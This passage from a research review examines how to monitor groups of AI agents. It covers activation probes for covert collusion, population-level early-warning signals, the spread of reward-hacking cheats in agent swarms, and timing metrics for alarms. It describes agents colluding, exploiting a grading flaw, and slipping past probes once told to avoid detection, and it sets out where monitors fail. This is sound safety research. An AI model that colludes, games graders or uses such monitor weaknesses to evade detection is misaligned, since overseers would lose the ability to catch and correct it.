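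The time of scoring can also make a monitor look better than it is. If researchers count a run as collusion only when the colluders voted for their option, a monitor that sees the vote can read the answer from it. Mohsin and Rahman tried a rule that uses no model and flags any run in which someone voted for that option. It reached an AUROC of 0.990 after the vote but detected nothing before it. For two language models that judged the conversations, the AUROC fell from 0.97 after the vote to 0.67 before it.

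Mohsin and Rahman say that the main NARCBench task has this flaw. The paper by Rose and colleagues is unclear on this, because they write in one passage that the recordings come from the three discussion rounds and in others that they come from the final recommendation. Either way, Rose and colleagues discarded every run in which a colluder voted for the other option. A fair test would score all attempts before the vote, including those that fail.

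In 57% of the committee attempts, no colluder publicly argued for the chosen option before the vote, so a text monitor had no such argument to read. To measure the effect, Mohsin and Rahman had a language model label which option each message supported. Three people checked 60 of the messages, and their majority label matched the model's on 97% of them. A classifier given every agent's position in every round caught 5% of all attempts at a false-alarm rate of 1%. It caught none of the attempts without public arguments, while the probe trained with refusers caught 77% of them.

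This classifier caught fewer attempts than two monitors that read the public discussion, so it isn't the upper limit for such monitors that Mohsin and Rahman take it to be. In the same test, a simple classifier based on word counts caught 20% of attempts, and a language model acting as judge caught 25%. Public messages evidently contain clues other than the option an agent supports.

A probe may still beat a text monitor because it has access to a secret instruction, even if the text monitor reads the public discussion well. The 57% figure also overstates the harm from the missed attempts, because most of them failed. Only 19% of the successful attempts had no public argument for the colluders' option.

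### What each comparison can prove

Mohsin and Rahman looked for the decision itself by training another probe on the agents that were free to choose. Of these, 1,802 joined the scheme and 560 refused. All of them had received the same instruction, so the probe could not use it to tell the two groups apart.

| Comparison | What differs, apart from the resulting messages | AUROC, probe trained with refusers | AUROC, probe trained on free choices |
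|---|---|---|---|
| Colluders and refusers, full input | Refusal note, goal, decision | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Colluders and refusers, instruction, note and private messages removed | Nothing else | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Free choosers who joined and who refused | Decision | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| Agents with a collusive goal trained into their weights and agents with honest training | Weights, goal, decision | 0.995 | 0.93 |

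The 0.98 is the most direct evidence that the activations contain information about the decision. But nobody assigned the choices at random, so the probe may partly respond to whatever made agents join, such as an especially persuasive motive. The 0.73 is useful because it comes from different agents and there is no instruction for the probe to detect, but like the 0.61, it is weakened by unfamiliar input. No single comparison isolates the decision, so the case that the probe detects it rests on several imperfect tests that agree.

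The probe trained on free choices is still a weak alarm. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it caught 19% of committee attempts before the vote. Adding harmless agents to its training data, including agents that were free to coordinate for an honest purpose, raised this to 45%. Mohsin and Rahman call these variants exploratory because they had not planned them in advance. Adding more examples of agents that joined did not help. The worst false alarms came from honest coordinators, which suggests that the probe partly detects private agreement, whatever it is about.

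### Goals trained into the weights

An agent can also have a harmful goal without any instruction, if it learned the goal in training. Mohsin and Rahman created such agents by training copies of the model on the replies of colluders who had acted on their instruction, with the instruction removed. They trained other copies on the replies of honest coordinators. In a pilot on ten new scenarios, all the copies received the same honest prompt. Those trained on colluders voted for the dishonest option 96% of the time, while those trained on honest coordinators never did.

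The probe trained with refusers separated the two kinds of copies with an AUROC of 0.995. Its AUROC was 0.991 on public messages written before any colluder had argued for the option in public. Two monitors that read only the public messages reached 0.76 and 0.81. The probe therefore does more than detect an instruction in the prompt.

The probe might be detecting how colluders write rather than the goal itself, because the copies had learned from colluders' replies. The alarm threshold also did not carry over to these runs. At the threshold that had given 1% false alarms in the earlier tests, the probe flagged every run with a collusive goal, but also 21% of the runs with honest copies and 28% of those with the original model. The probe trained on free choices raised no false alarms here, but it caught only 14% of the harmful runs.

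Mohsin and Rahman tested more directly whether the probe's direction plays a causal role in collusion. When they erased it from colluders' activations during writing, the success rate of collusion fell from 41% to 26%. Erasing a random direction had no such effect. However, adding the probe's direction to refusers' activations did not make them collude. The model seems to use the information in this direction when it colludes, but that information is not enough to cause collusion.

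### When the alarm comes, and for whom

A probe that mostly detects instructions can still be useful if the operator cannot see the instruction, such as when an attacker plants it in a web page that an agent reads. In the committee runs, a live version of Mohsin and Rahman's alarm caught 93% of attempts with 0.8% false alarms, usually in the round when the instruction arrived. This gave a lead time of one to three rounds of discussion before the vote. The alarm may not come before the onset, however, because it needs a public message from the agent, and that message may already be the first attempt to steer the committee. The threshold also has to be set on wordings that the probe has not seen before, or false alarms rise.

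Agents that know about the monitor are harder to catch. In a test with a fixed threshold, recall fell from 87% to 71% when the prompt mentioned the monitor, and to 55% when it also told colluders to avoid detection. Nobody in this study trained agents to evade the probe, but such training could reduce recall further.

The evidence that probes can detect collusion that arises without instruction is poor. Mohsin and Rahman applied their probe to published runs from the environment in which agents approve each other's work, and its AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance. A simple classifier based on word counts reached 0.89 because the agents discussed the collusion openly in their channel. In their own runs, Rose and colleagues found open reasoning about collusion in only 2 of 229 rounds. They looked at the agents' written justifications and reflections, so the two papers may disagree because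 they examined different text.

In the purchasing example, nobody tells the two agents to split the order. A probe trained on agents that were told to collude would therefore have no instruction to detect at step 6, and no published test gives good reason to expect it to raise an alarm there. The purchasing agent's remark about missing the delivery date is a more promising signal, and an operator can read it without access to the model's activations.

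## Signals in whole populations of agents

Some signs of trouble can be seen only by looking at the whole group. For example, one agent's messages or activations could not have revealed what share of OpenAI's agents had joined the Hugging Face attack. If measures like this change in a recognisable way before they jump, a monitor could give early warning without knowing what the agents are planning. Research on ecosystems and the climate offers a theory of which changes to look for, but there is very little evidence that it works for AI agents.

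### Slow recovery as a warning sign

A tipping point is a threshold at which a small change in conditions abruptly shifts a system into a different state. In *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues (2009) wrote that tipping points are extremely difficult to predict, but they reported growing evidence that many kinds of system, from ecosystems to financial markets, show similar signals near a threshold.

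The central signal is slow recovery. In a group of agents where about 5% break a rule at any time, bad advice might push the share to 13%, after which it falls back as other agents correct the mistake. Near a tipping point, the influences that pull the share back weaken, so recovery takes longer. Researchers call this critical slowing down.

A simple model shows how an operator could detect it without knowing where the threshold is. Let *x*(*t*) be the distance between the share and its usual value at step *t*:

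*x*(*t* + 1) = φ*x*(*t*) + noise

The number φ is the fraction of a disturbance that remains after one step. At φ = 0.5, an excess of 8 percentage points shrinks to 4, then 2, then 1. At φ = 1, it never fades. The noise represents new disturbances, which are independent of earlier ones and have variance σ².

Once the system has settled, the variance of *x* is the same at every step, so it equals φ² times itself, plus σ², which gives a variance of σ²/(1 − φ²). The correlation between each value and the next, called the lag-1 autocorrelation, is φ.

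| φ (lag-1 autocorrelation) | Steps until half of a disturbance has faded | Variance of *x* |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.33σ² |
| 0.9 | 7 | 5.26σ² |
| 0.98 | 34 | 25.3σ² |

New disturbances are equally large in all three rows, but the variance rises nineteenfold because old disturbances linger and add to the new ones. An operator can therefore calculate the variance and autocorrelation over a moving window of recent data and check whether both are rising.

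The theory has passed a direct laboratory test. In *Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience Before a Tipping Point* (2012), Dai, Vorselen and colleagues brought yeast populations closer and closer to collapse. Near the tipping point, fluctuations in population density became larger and lasted longer.

Groups of agents can change much faster than an operator can collect the data for such an estimate. If the true φ is 0.5, an estimate from 20 measurements could easily fall between about 0.1 and 0.9, while one from 500 measurements would usually fall between 0.42 and 0.58.

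### Tipping without a warning

Critical slowing down, in which a system takes longer to recover from disturbances, precedes only one kind of tipping, in which conditions slowly worsen until the current state is no longer stable. *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions* (2025) separates this kind from tipping caused by random shocks or by conditions that change too quickly. A single large shock can tip a system that is still recovering at its normal speed. An agent posting a working exploit to a shared board is probably closer to a shock than to a slow decline.

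In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) criticised the many studies that had tested the signals on systems already known to have tipped. They simulated systems that could tip only by chance, with no threshold approaching, and analysed only those that did. The usual warning signals appeared too often in these records, because a chance transition tends to follow several shocks in the same direction, which can look like slow recovery. OpenAI's search through its old training runs has the same weakness. The yeast experiment avoids it by using replicate populations under controlled conditions.

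The signals can also be absent before a gradual transition. Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos (2013) showed this in fairly simple ecological models in *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning*. A system with several variables may recover slowly in one direction and quickly in all others, so monitoring the wrong quantity gives no warning. For example, the number of messages among agents could return to normal quickly while their willingness to follow a rule recovers more and more slowly. Boerlijst and colleagues add that people often learn enough to choose the right quantity only after the collapse. In systems with many variables, the signals may also appear only very close to the threshold, according to *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026).

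These signals can also give false alarms. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) warns that variance and autocorrelation can rise because outside disturbances have changed, even if no tipping point exists. If customers start sending requests in longer bursts, for instance, that alone may make the agents' error rate fluctuate more slowly and more widely. *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis* (Jäger and Füllsack, 2019) identifies classes of systems that always show the signals and never tip.

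Results from nature are less encouraging than those from the laboratory. O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023) state their conclusion in their title, *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*. *No evidence of critical slowing down in two endangered Hawaiian honeycreepers* reports no slowing in either bird population and notes that a conservation manager, unlike an experimenter, does not know whether a population is about to crash. The operator of a group of agents has the same uncertainty about the group.

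### The dispute over the Flash Crash

Financial markets are a closer comparison because competing firms' trading algorithms interact there at high speed. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. Researchers later argued over whether a measure called the volume-synchronised probability of informed trading (VPIN) had given a warning.

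VPIN measures how one-sided trading is. It divides trades into successive buckets of equal volume and averages the imbalance over recent buckets:

VPIN = average of |volume started by buyers − volume started by sellers| / bucket volume

A bucket of 1,000 contracts contributes 0.4 if buyers start the trades in 700 of them and sellers start the trades in the other 300. The reasoning is that firms that stand ready to trade with everyone lose money when orders keep coming mostly from one side. If those firms withdraw, even ordinary orders can move prices a long way.

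Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2011), in *The Microstructure of the "Flash Crash"*, reported that VPIN was unusually high before the crash and proposed it as a warning signal. Andersen and Bondarenko (2014) disagreed in *VPIN and the Flash Crash*. They calculated that VPIN reached its record high after the crash and that most of its ability to predict came from a mechanical link with trading volume.

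Andersen and Bondarenko's objections are the more damaging, because a warning signal has to appear before the event it warns of and add information that simpler measures don't provide. Any population signal for AI agents should meet the same two requirements. For instance, a complicated index of the traffic on OpenAI's message board would have to predict harm better than a plain count of messages.

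*Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical Transitions* studied larger market crashes. It found that variability rose before every known crash it examined, but it did not find the slow recovery that the theory predicts. Variability also rose strongly in seven periods that were not followed by a crash, and a rise did not indicate when a crash would come.

### Tipping points among language models

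Experiments show that groups of language models have tipping points. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had agents play a naming game. In each turn, two randomly chosen agents each picked one of two letters, gaining points if they matched and losing points if they didn't. Most of the groups had 24 agents, and each agent remembered its last five turns, so groups settled on one letter without central instruction.

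The researchers then added committed agents that always chose the other letter. The group stayed divided until these agents reached a critical share of the population, above which everyone switched. That share ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the group had started with. Similar experiments with people had suggested a threshold of about 25%, so a threshold measured in people, or in one model, is a poor guide to the threshold in another model.

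Agents running one model, Llama 3.1 70B, abandoned the weaker letter without any committed agents among them. The published choice rates may help explain why. After two successful turns with the stronger letter, M, the agents chose it again 99.9% of the time, compared with 98.9% for the weaker letter, Q. A difference of one percentage point in individual choices accompanied a large difference in the group's stability. An operator could measure this tendency to deviate before deployment, although Ashery and colleagues did not test it as a warning signal and used models from 2023 and 2024.

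De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, came closer to a forecast. They repeatedly showed one agent the opinions of all the others and asked it to choose between opinions A and B. Let *m* be the share for A minus the share for B. For almost all of nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, the probability of choosing A followed the same S-shaped curve:

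P(*m*) = ½ × (1 + tanh[β(*m* + *h*)])

Here β measures how strongly the model follows the majority, and *h* measures its own preference for A. If β is above 1 and the preference is weak enough, the group has two stable states and can get stuck in the one its members would not normally choose. More than 60% of the pairs fell in this range for Gemma 3 27B, and about 30% did for GPT-5 mini. De Marzo and colleagues call the unpreferred state misaligned, but their pairs include cats and dogs, so that state isn't necessarily harmful.

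They also added stubborn agents that never changed their opinion. In a group of 50 using Gemma, 35 stubborn agents reversed the majority on whether to classify people by self-identified gender or biological sex. The group kept the new opinion after the stubborn agents left. On renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect. The tipping points predicted from β and *h* generally matched those observed. An operator could therefore estimate the danger beforehand by showing a model made-up lists of opinions, at least for a choice this simple. The estimate may not hold for real agents, which remember, argue and see only some of the others.

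De Marzo and colleagues did not measure recovery times, but their equations allow an estimate. Let *z* be the number of stubborn agents divided by the number of regular ones, and let *m* now cover only the regular agents. If one round contains as many updates as there are regular agents, a small deviation from the stable state fades at this rate per round:

recovery rate = 1 − β(1 − *m*²) / (1 + *z*)

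The rate reaches zero exactly at the tipping point. In one example, 50 regular agents have β = 2 and no preference, most of them support A, and an attacker adds stubborn supporters of B one at a time.

| Stubborn agents | Regular agents that support A | Rounds until about a third of a disturbance remains | Autocorrelation from one round to the next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 1.2 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 95% | 1.6 | 0.53 |
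| 8 | 90% | 2.6 | 0.68 |
| 9 | 87% | 4.4 | 0.80 |
| 10 | The majority switches to B | – | – |

The last column uses the standard formula in *Prospects for acoustically monitoring ecosystem tipping points* (2025), where autocorrelation falls exponentially as the recovery rate rises. Most of the slowing occurs as the last few stubborn agents are added. Support for A falls from 98% to 87% as the stubborn agents are added, so counting opinions might work as well as measuring recovery. Chance could tip a group of 50 earlier than the equations predict, and an attacker who added all ten agents at once would leave no gradual change to detect.

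### Has anyone measured slowing recovery?

Apparently only one study has measured how close a population of language-model agents is to collapse. *Human Values Matter* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulated communities of GPT-4o agents that worked in shared factories, traded, helped and attacked one another. An agent that could not pay for its daily needs dropped out. The study used prompts to weaken a particular value in half of the agents and estimated how far the community's stable size was above the size at which it would collapse.

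| Value weakened | Distance from stable size to collapse threshold (agents) | Lag-1 autocorrelation of population size |
|---|---|---|
| Tradition | 21.4 | 0.958 |
| None | 19.0 | 0.985 |
| Power | 11.2 | 0.989 |
| Benevolence | 5.4 | 0.993 |

Communities nearer to collapse had higher autocorrelation, as the theory predicts. But this result compares four separate conditions rather than tracking one community as it approached collapse. The calculation also used only runs that stayed stable, so it does not give a lead time or a false-alarm rate.

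The simple model does not fit the data well either. With a φ of 0.958, the correlation between population sizes eight days apart should still be about 0.71. In the communities with weakened tradition, the measured correlation had turned negative by a gap of about eight days. Population size also changes slowly because most agents survive from one day to the next, which raises the autocorrelation in every condition. The result is a reason to run the proper experiment, in which researchers would move many communities slowly toward collapse, keep others stable, and count the alarms in both groups.

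### How fast a cheat can spread

Google DeepMind's *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* shows how little time a population monitor may have. It appeared on 3 September 2026, according to The Indian Express. The researchers gave 100 agents 71 mathematical conjectures to prove and told them not to cheat. The agents could use a public board, direct messages and a library that automatically stored every accepted proof.

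The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that the run started at 11:18 UTC and that by 12:15 the agents had solved 37 problems legitimately. Then one agent found a flaw in the grading program. Others found its proofs in the library and copied the method, and by 12:43 the agents had used it on all 34 remaining problems.

Only 14% of the agents cheated, and 62% never noticed the cheating, so an alarm that required a majority would never have gone off. The rate of accepted proofs would have been a better signal. It rose from about 0.65 per minute in the first 57 minutes to about 1.2 per minute in the next 28, even though the agents had failed to solve the remaining problems for almost an hour. An operator could have noticed this without reading any messages. An alarm based on this rate would still have gone off only after the cheating began, and an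 honest breakthrough that solved many problems at once could also have triggered it.

The Next Web reports that the behaviour recurred in independent runs, but all the agents used Gemini 3.1 Pro. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) examined such copying in 17 experiments with several models. The agents received programming problems with one faulty test that every correct program failed. They could report the fault or break the rules by writing code to pass the test.

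A single accepted cheat in the team's shared record raised the share of agents that cheated from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1, from 17% to 58% for GPT-5.6-terra and from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. A team may therefore go from mostly honest to mostly cheating in one step, without a gradual increase for a monitor to observe.

In larger groups, cheating took several rounds to spread. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 GPT-5.6-luna agents, in which each agent saw six neighbours' code from the previous round. One planted agent always cheated, and 64 planted agents were always honest. When the honest agents said nothing, the share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Across the networks, agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for agents with none.

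An operator could use this pattern to predict which agents will cheat next. A monitor that flagged every agent with a cheating neighbour would have a precision of 44%. If the two rates stayed constant, its recall would be about 86% when 11% of agents cheat and 98% when 30% do. The warning would come one round before the flagged agent cheats. However, the monitor must first recognise the neighbour's cheat, and an operator who can do that could remove the cheat from view instead. On the next problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the networks, unlike De Marzo's groups, did not stay tipped.

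### What agents' own reports are worth

In the DeepMind run, 24% of the agents acted against the cheating without being told to. According to The Next Web, one agent audited the library and told three others that the proofs were fraudulent. Another used its own test to confirm the flaw, chose not to exploit it, warned everyone on the public board and filed a bug report. Some organised a boycott. The agents' complaints went to a feedback channel that the researchers read only after the run.

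The press accounts give no time for the first report, so we don't know how long before 12:43, when the last problem was gone, it came. The audit must have come after the first fraudulent proof entered the library, so it was a detection rather than an early warning. Someone reading the channel would have had less than half an hour to act on it.

These reports have an advantage over a rise in variance, because they identify what is wrong and a person can check it. The bug report, for example, described the method, so a person could check whether the flaw was there. But the accounts don't include the number of false accusations or the number of complaints an honest run produces. The agents also had a reason to accuse one another, because each problem went permanently to the first agent that solved it. One agent guessed that the run was a test of its behaviour, so agents might report less in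 ordinary work.

Vaid's experiments show that an honest agent can report a problem before any agent cheats, because the faulty test was there from the start. Claude Opus 5.5 stopped and explained what was wrong with the test in all 84 cases in which it saw a teammate's accepted cheat. An operator who read such reports from the first agents would learn about the faulty test before other agents exploited it. The number of reports to expect depends on the model, since most GPT-5.6-luna agents in the same position copied the cheat.

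Warnings that only other agents read had a more limited effect. In the networks, they kept cheating at 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without them. In small teams, the result depended on whether the system had already accepted the cheat:

| What the agents saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| One unlabelled cheat, no warning | 76% |
| One unlabelled cheat, one warning | 15% |
| One unlabelled cheat, two warnings | 3% |
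| A cheat labelled as accepted, one warning | 82% |

The last row comes from a separate experiment, in which 20% still cheated after the same warning about an unlabelled cheat. Vaid sees this as one reason the reports in the DeepMind run did not stop the spread, since the grader had already accepted the fraudulent proofs. Rejecting a cheat isn't enough either. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one in the record also cheated. Agents' reports are therefore most useful when they reach someone who can fix the flaw and remove the cheat from the shared record.

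### Who can see the whole population

In all of these experiments, the researchers had every agent's record. When agents belong to different operators, each operator sees only some of the records, as OpenAI and Hugging Face did in July 2026. Help Net Security's *When AI agents interact, risk can emerge without warning* describes a study by the Fraunhofer Institute for Open Communication Systems. A similar problem arises in one of the study's scenarios, where agents manage electricity for households, groups of customers, national grids and cross-border trade. A shift that begins among household agents could affect prices across the grid while each household's record looks normal.

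Small samples also hide changes that larger ones reveal. Suppose ten firms run 20 agents each, and 10% of all agents break a rule. By chance alone, the measured share of rule-breakers will typically vary by about 7 percentage points in a single firm, but only about 2 in the combined population. A slow swing of 4 points would therefore be visible in the pooled data but not in any single firm's.

To pool the data, the firms would need logs with synchronised times and a shared definition of breaking the rule. Each firm could then report how many of its agents were active in a given minute and how many had set off an alarm. Variance and autocorrelation can be calculated from these counts, so the firms would not have to exchange private messages. They would have to share much more to read the agents' complaints or trace a cheat from one agent to the next.

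The counts also depend on reliable identifiers. One agent with 50 accounts can look like 50 agents, and De Marzo and colleagues note that a small group can tip a population by posting more than everyone else. An identifier would have to show which accounts belong to the same agent and which operator is responsible for it. Google's Agent2Agent protocol, published in 2025, provides part of this. Each agent that uses it publishes a card, which can name the agent's provider and describes what the agent can do but does not record how it behaves.

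The owner of a shared service can often best calculate these signals, because all the service's traffic passes through its systems. Outsiders can sometimes see the traffic too. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, describes how researchers found 18,000 posts that AI agents had written on a German message board to communicate during a web-retrieval task. The posts were public, but it was the agents' statements about themselves that linked them to OpenAI. Without those statements or a reliable identifier, the researchers might not have known whom to contact.

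If firms shared incidents, each could use what the others discovered to protect itself, and they would have the confirmed cases needed to set alarm thresholds. The public AI Incident Database mostly records harm that is already known, and it does not give operators a live channel for telling one another that their agents are asking for stolen passwords.

Tools for overseeing networks of agents are still largely a research goal. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Networks of Agents and Emergent Properties* lists such tools, and protocols for interaction between agents, among the work the foundation would like to fund. According to The Indian Express, the DeepMind researchers recommend giving agents attractive channels that people can monitor and audit, because agents without legitimate channels may build hidden ones. A single operator can provide such channels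 today, but competing firms sharing a channel would also need to agree on who reads it and who may stop another firm's agents.

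## Measuring whether a warning comes early enough

A monitor can separate harmful runs from harmless ones almost perfectly and still raise every alarm too late. AUROC for whole runs doesn't measure timing, because it is calculated from one score per run, usually the monitor's highest, regardless of when that score occurred.

### Equal scores, different timing

Suppose three monitors score the same failing run, in which the unwanted behaviour begins at step 7. Each raises an alarm when its score reaches 0.5.

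| Monitor | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 (onset) | 8 | 9 | 10 | First alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 5 steps before the onset |
| B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 step before |
| C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 2 steps after |

If all failing runs look like this one and no harmless run scores above 0.4, all three monitors have an AUROC of 1, a recall of 100% and no false alarms, but only A and B give an early warning.

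De Negri and colleagues produced the same effect with real scores, using probes they had trained to recognise when a language model is about to get stuck repeating itself. They altered the scores of three probes in two ways that kept the highest score of every response, and therefore the AUROC, unchanged. When they shuffled the scores within each response, about 95% of first alarms on failing responses came before the repetition began, compared with only 1–2% when they removed every score except the highest.

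The Epic Sepsis Model, which hospitals use to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, had an AUROC of 0.87 over all its predictions. The AUROC was 0.62 for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.47, slightly worse than chance, for those made before doctors had ordered the first tests or treatment. The model may partly have reacted to the doctors' own suspicion. A monitor of AI agents could likewise score well by reacting to a checking agent that has already noticed the error.

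### How PREWARN scores an alarm

PREWARN, the protocol that De Negri and colleagues propose, scores each alarm by its position relative to the onset of the failure. Someone must first label the onset in every failing response, both in a validation set for tuning the monitor and in a separate test set. For repetitive text, the onset is the first token of the first loop, before a reader can see that the text will repeat.

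The operator then chooses an acceptable error rate and uses the validation set to find the threshold that meets it. The case study limited the share of healthy responses that raise an alarm. With a 5% limit and 1,000 healthy responses, at most 50 may raise one, so the operator sets the threshold just above the 51st-highest peak score. If a missed failure is worse than a false alarm, the operator can limit missed failures instead.

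With the threshold fixed, the monitor runs on the test responses. At each token it may use only the information available at that point. Three measures then describe the timing of its alarms:

- Early-warning rate: of the failing responses that raise an alarm, the share whose first alarm comes before the onset.
- Lead: the median distance between the first alarm and the onset.
- Warning coverage: the share of tokens that the monitor flags in the 256 tokens before each onset.

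These measures can mislead when reported alone. A monitor that catches only one failure in a hundred, but catches it early, has an early-warning rate of 100%, so the rate should be reported with recall. A monitor that flags almost everything has high warning coverage, so De Negri and colleagues also report how much it flags further back from the failure.

To measure how many alarms are early by luck, the protocol includes a comparison with random alarms. These flag each token with the same small probability, set to meet the same false-alarm limit. A random first alarm is about equally likely to fall anywhere in a response, so if the onset comes a third of the way through, about a third of these alarms will be early. In the case study, random alarms had an early-warning rate of 17% to 34%, depending on the model. They also had an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.90, because failing responses were longer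 and so had more tokens that could score high by chance.

### The case study on repetitive text

De Negri and colleagues sampled ten responses to each of 3,630 prompts from three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The main test set contained 116 failing responses from Apertus, 284 from Llama 3.1 and 315 from Mistral.

On Apertus, the AUROC stayed above 0.96 at every layer the probe read, but warning coverage was seven times higher at the best layer than at the worst. A rule that only checked whether a response had reached the length limit had an AUROC of about 0.999 on all three models, but it could flag a loop only after the loop had filled the rest of the response.

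The table gives the early-warning rate of the simplest probes, the rate for random alarms in brackets, and the position of the median first alarm.

| Model | At most 1% false alarms | At most 5% | At most 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | 43% (22%), 38 tokens after the onset | 66% (25%), 172 before | 75% (28%), 253 before |
| Llama 3.1 | 18% (32%), 250 after | 59% (34%), 137 before | 72% (37%), 368 before |
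| Mistral | 8% (15%), 300 after | 26% (17%), 108 after | 38% (20%), 57 after |

The researchers also trained probes that need more computation and read the text through an adjusted copy of the model. At the 5% limit, the median first alarm for each probe of either kind on Apertus and Llama came between 137 and 236 tokens before the loop began. On Mistral, most alarms from both kinds of probe came late. The simple Mistral probe flagged 3% of the tokens just before the loop and 5% of tokens further back, so it detected no sign of an approaching loop.

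The 1% column matters most for an operator who can tolerate few false alarms. In that column, the median first alarm is late on every model, and the early-warning rate on Llama and Mistral is lower than that of random alarms. A published lead time therefore means little unless the false-alarm limit is reported with it.

On two kinds of prompt not seen in training, the probes' early-warning rate at the nominal 5% limit fell to 20% on Llama and 12% on Mistral. The false-alarm rate also fell, to 0.3%, so the threshold was stricter on these prompts than intended. This may explain much of the drop in the early-warning rates, since they are close to those in the 1% column.

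All of this evidence concerns looping, a mechanical failure in single models, and a reader can usually find where a loop starts. Even in this case, the warning may partly reflect the length of the response, because on Apertus and Llama the loops usually began past the point where a typical healthy response ends.

### Whose step is the onset?

A group of agents doesn't produce a single stream of text in which a first token can be marked. In the purchasing example, whether an alarm right after step 8 is a detection or a warning depends on when collusion begins. If it begins with the proposal to split the order, the alarm is a detection. If it begins when the purchasing agent starts drafting the smaller orders, the alarm is a warning one step ahead, and if it begins with the first submitted order, the warning is four steps ahead.

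One solution is to choose the earliest step at which an intervention would have changed the outcome, as *StepFinder* (2026) does for errors in multi-agent systems. However, its definition assumes that only one agent acts at each step. On a message board with hundreds of agents working at once, several could start the same behaviour independently, and the first may not have influenced the others.

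Another solution is to define the onset for the group as a whole. In *WolfSociety* (2026), a simulated financial market counts as collapsed when harmful behaviour has spread widely and either prices or liquidity (the ease of trading) are badly disturbed. The three cutoffs, for spread, prices and liquidity, are a matter of judgement, so the researchers moved them together to see whether their conclusions changed. *WolfSociety* studies how many harmful agents a society can withstand, but a test of a monitor could use the same check. A claim of early warning is weak if the alarm counts as early only under the latest of several plausible onsets.

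Researchers can avoid the problem by introducing the failure themselves. In *CASPIAN*, Venkatesh, Isbarov and colleagues (2026) describe a monitor that estimates how strongly each agent influences the others and raises an alarm when that influence grows and spreads. They count turns from the one in which an attacker's instruction enters the system. In teams built with AutoGen, a common framework for linking agents, the monitor identified 79% of attacks within five turns, compared with 52% for the best competing method.

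Mohsin and Rahman also know the exact onset in their committee runs, because it is the round in which the colluders receive their secret instruction. Their alarm had a median delay of zero rounds. This is the best possible result in their set-up, because a colluder's input is identical to an honest agent's until the instruction arrives. Planting a failure makes the onset easy to label but gives an alarm nothing to detect beforehand, so a test of early warning needs failures that develop out of the agents' own work.

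The same consideration determines whether an alarm before the onset deserves credit. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors on single coding agents and treated such alarms as false alarms. One monitor with 847 fixed rules raised an alarm in 86% of the harmful runs, but more than three quarters of its alarms came before any violation. De Negri and colleagues would count these alarms as early.

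*StepShield* reasonably gives no credit for alarms raised before the violation. The paper generated harmful and harmless runs in pairs that were meant to differ only in the violation, so the earlier steps should contain no sign of it. The same rule would discard real warnings of failures that develop gradually. Harmless runs of the same tasks can show whether an early alarm is a real warning. If a monitor raises alarms at the same points in those runs, it is responding to the task rather than to signs of harm.

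### Getting annotators to agree

Four annotators reviewed the runs in *StepShield*, and their agreement on the first violating step reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.82. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For example, if two people choose the same step in 84% of runs and would do so in 10% by chance, κ is (0.84 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10), or 0.82. This agreement is high, but the runs averaged about 13 steps, each harmful run contained one deliberate violation, and the researchers regenerated any run that failed review.

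People agree less about failures in teams of agents. *DiLLS* (2026) describes a tool that summarises the records of multi-agent systems to help people find what went wrong. Even with this help, only 58% of the failures were found by all three participants, and 17% were found by just one. These figures measure whether people noticed a failure at all, which is easier than agreeing on the step where it began.

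Language models are not yet a safe substitute. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) compares several automated methods, using a small model, on the failed runs that Zhang and colleagues collected. For hand-designed systems, many of the predicted steps were more than 30 steps from the labelled one. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) reports that failures in one such system, Magentic-One, mostly begin in the early steps. The automated method found the right step only 8% of the time for those early errors, compared with 52% for errors in the last third.

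Mistakes of this kind can make a monitor look better than it is. If the true onset is near the start of a run, a wrong label will usually be too late, and a late label can make detections after the onset look like warnings before it. De Negri and colleagues saw this on a small scale when they had Claude Sonnet 5 label the loops and human reviewers check the test responses. On Apertus, the reviewers moved 13 of 139 onsets by at least 256 tokens, and in ten of these the model's label had been 380 to 1,250 tokens too late. With the corrected labels, warning coverage on Apertus fell by up to 5 percentage points on familiar kinds of prompt and up to 12 on new ones.

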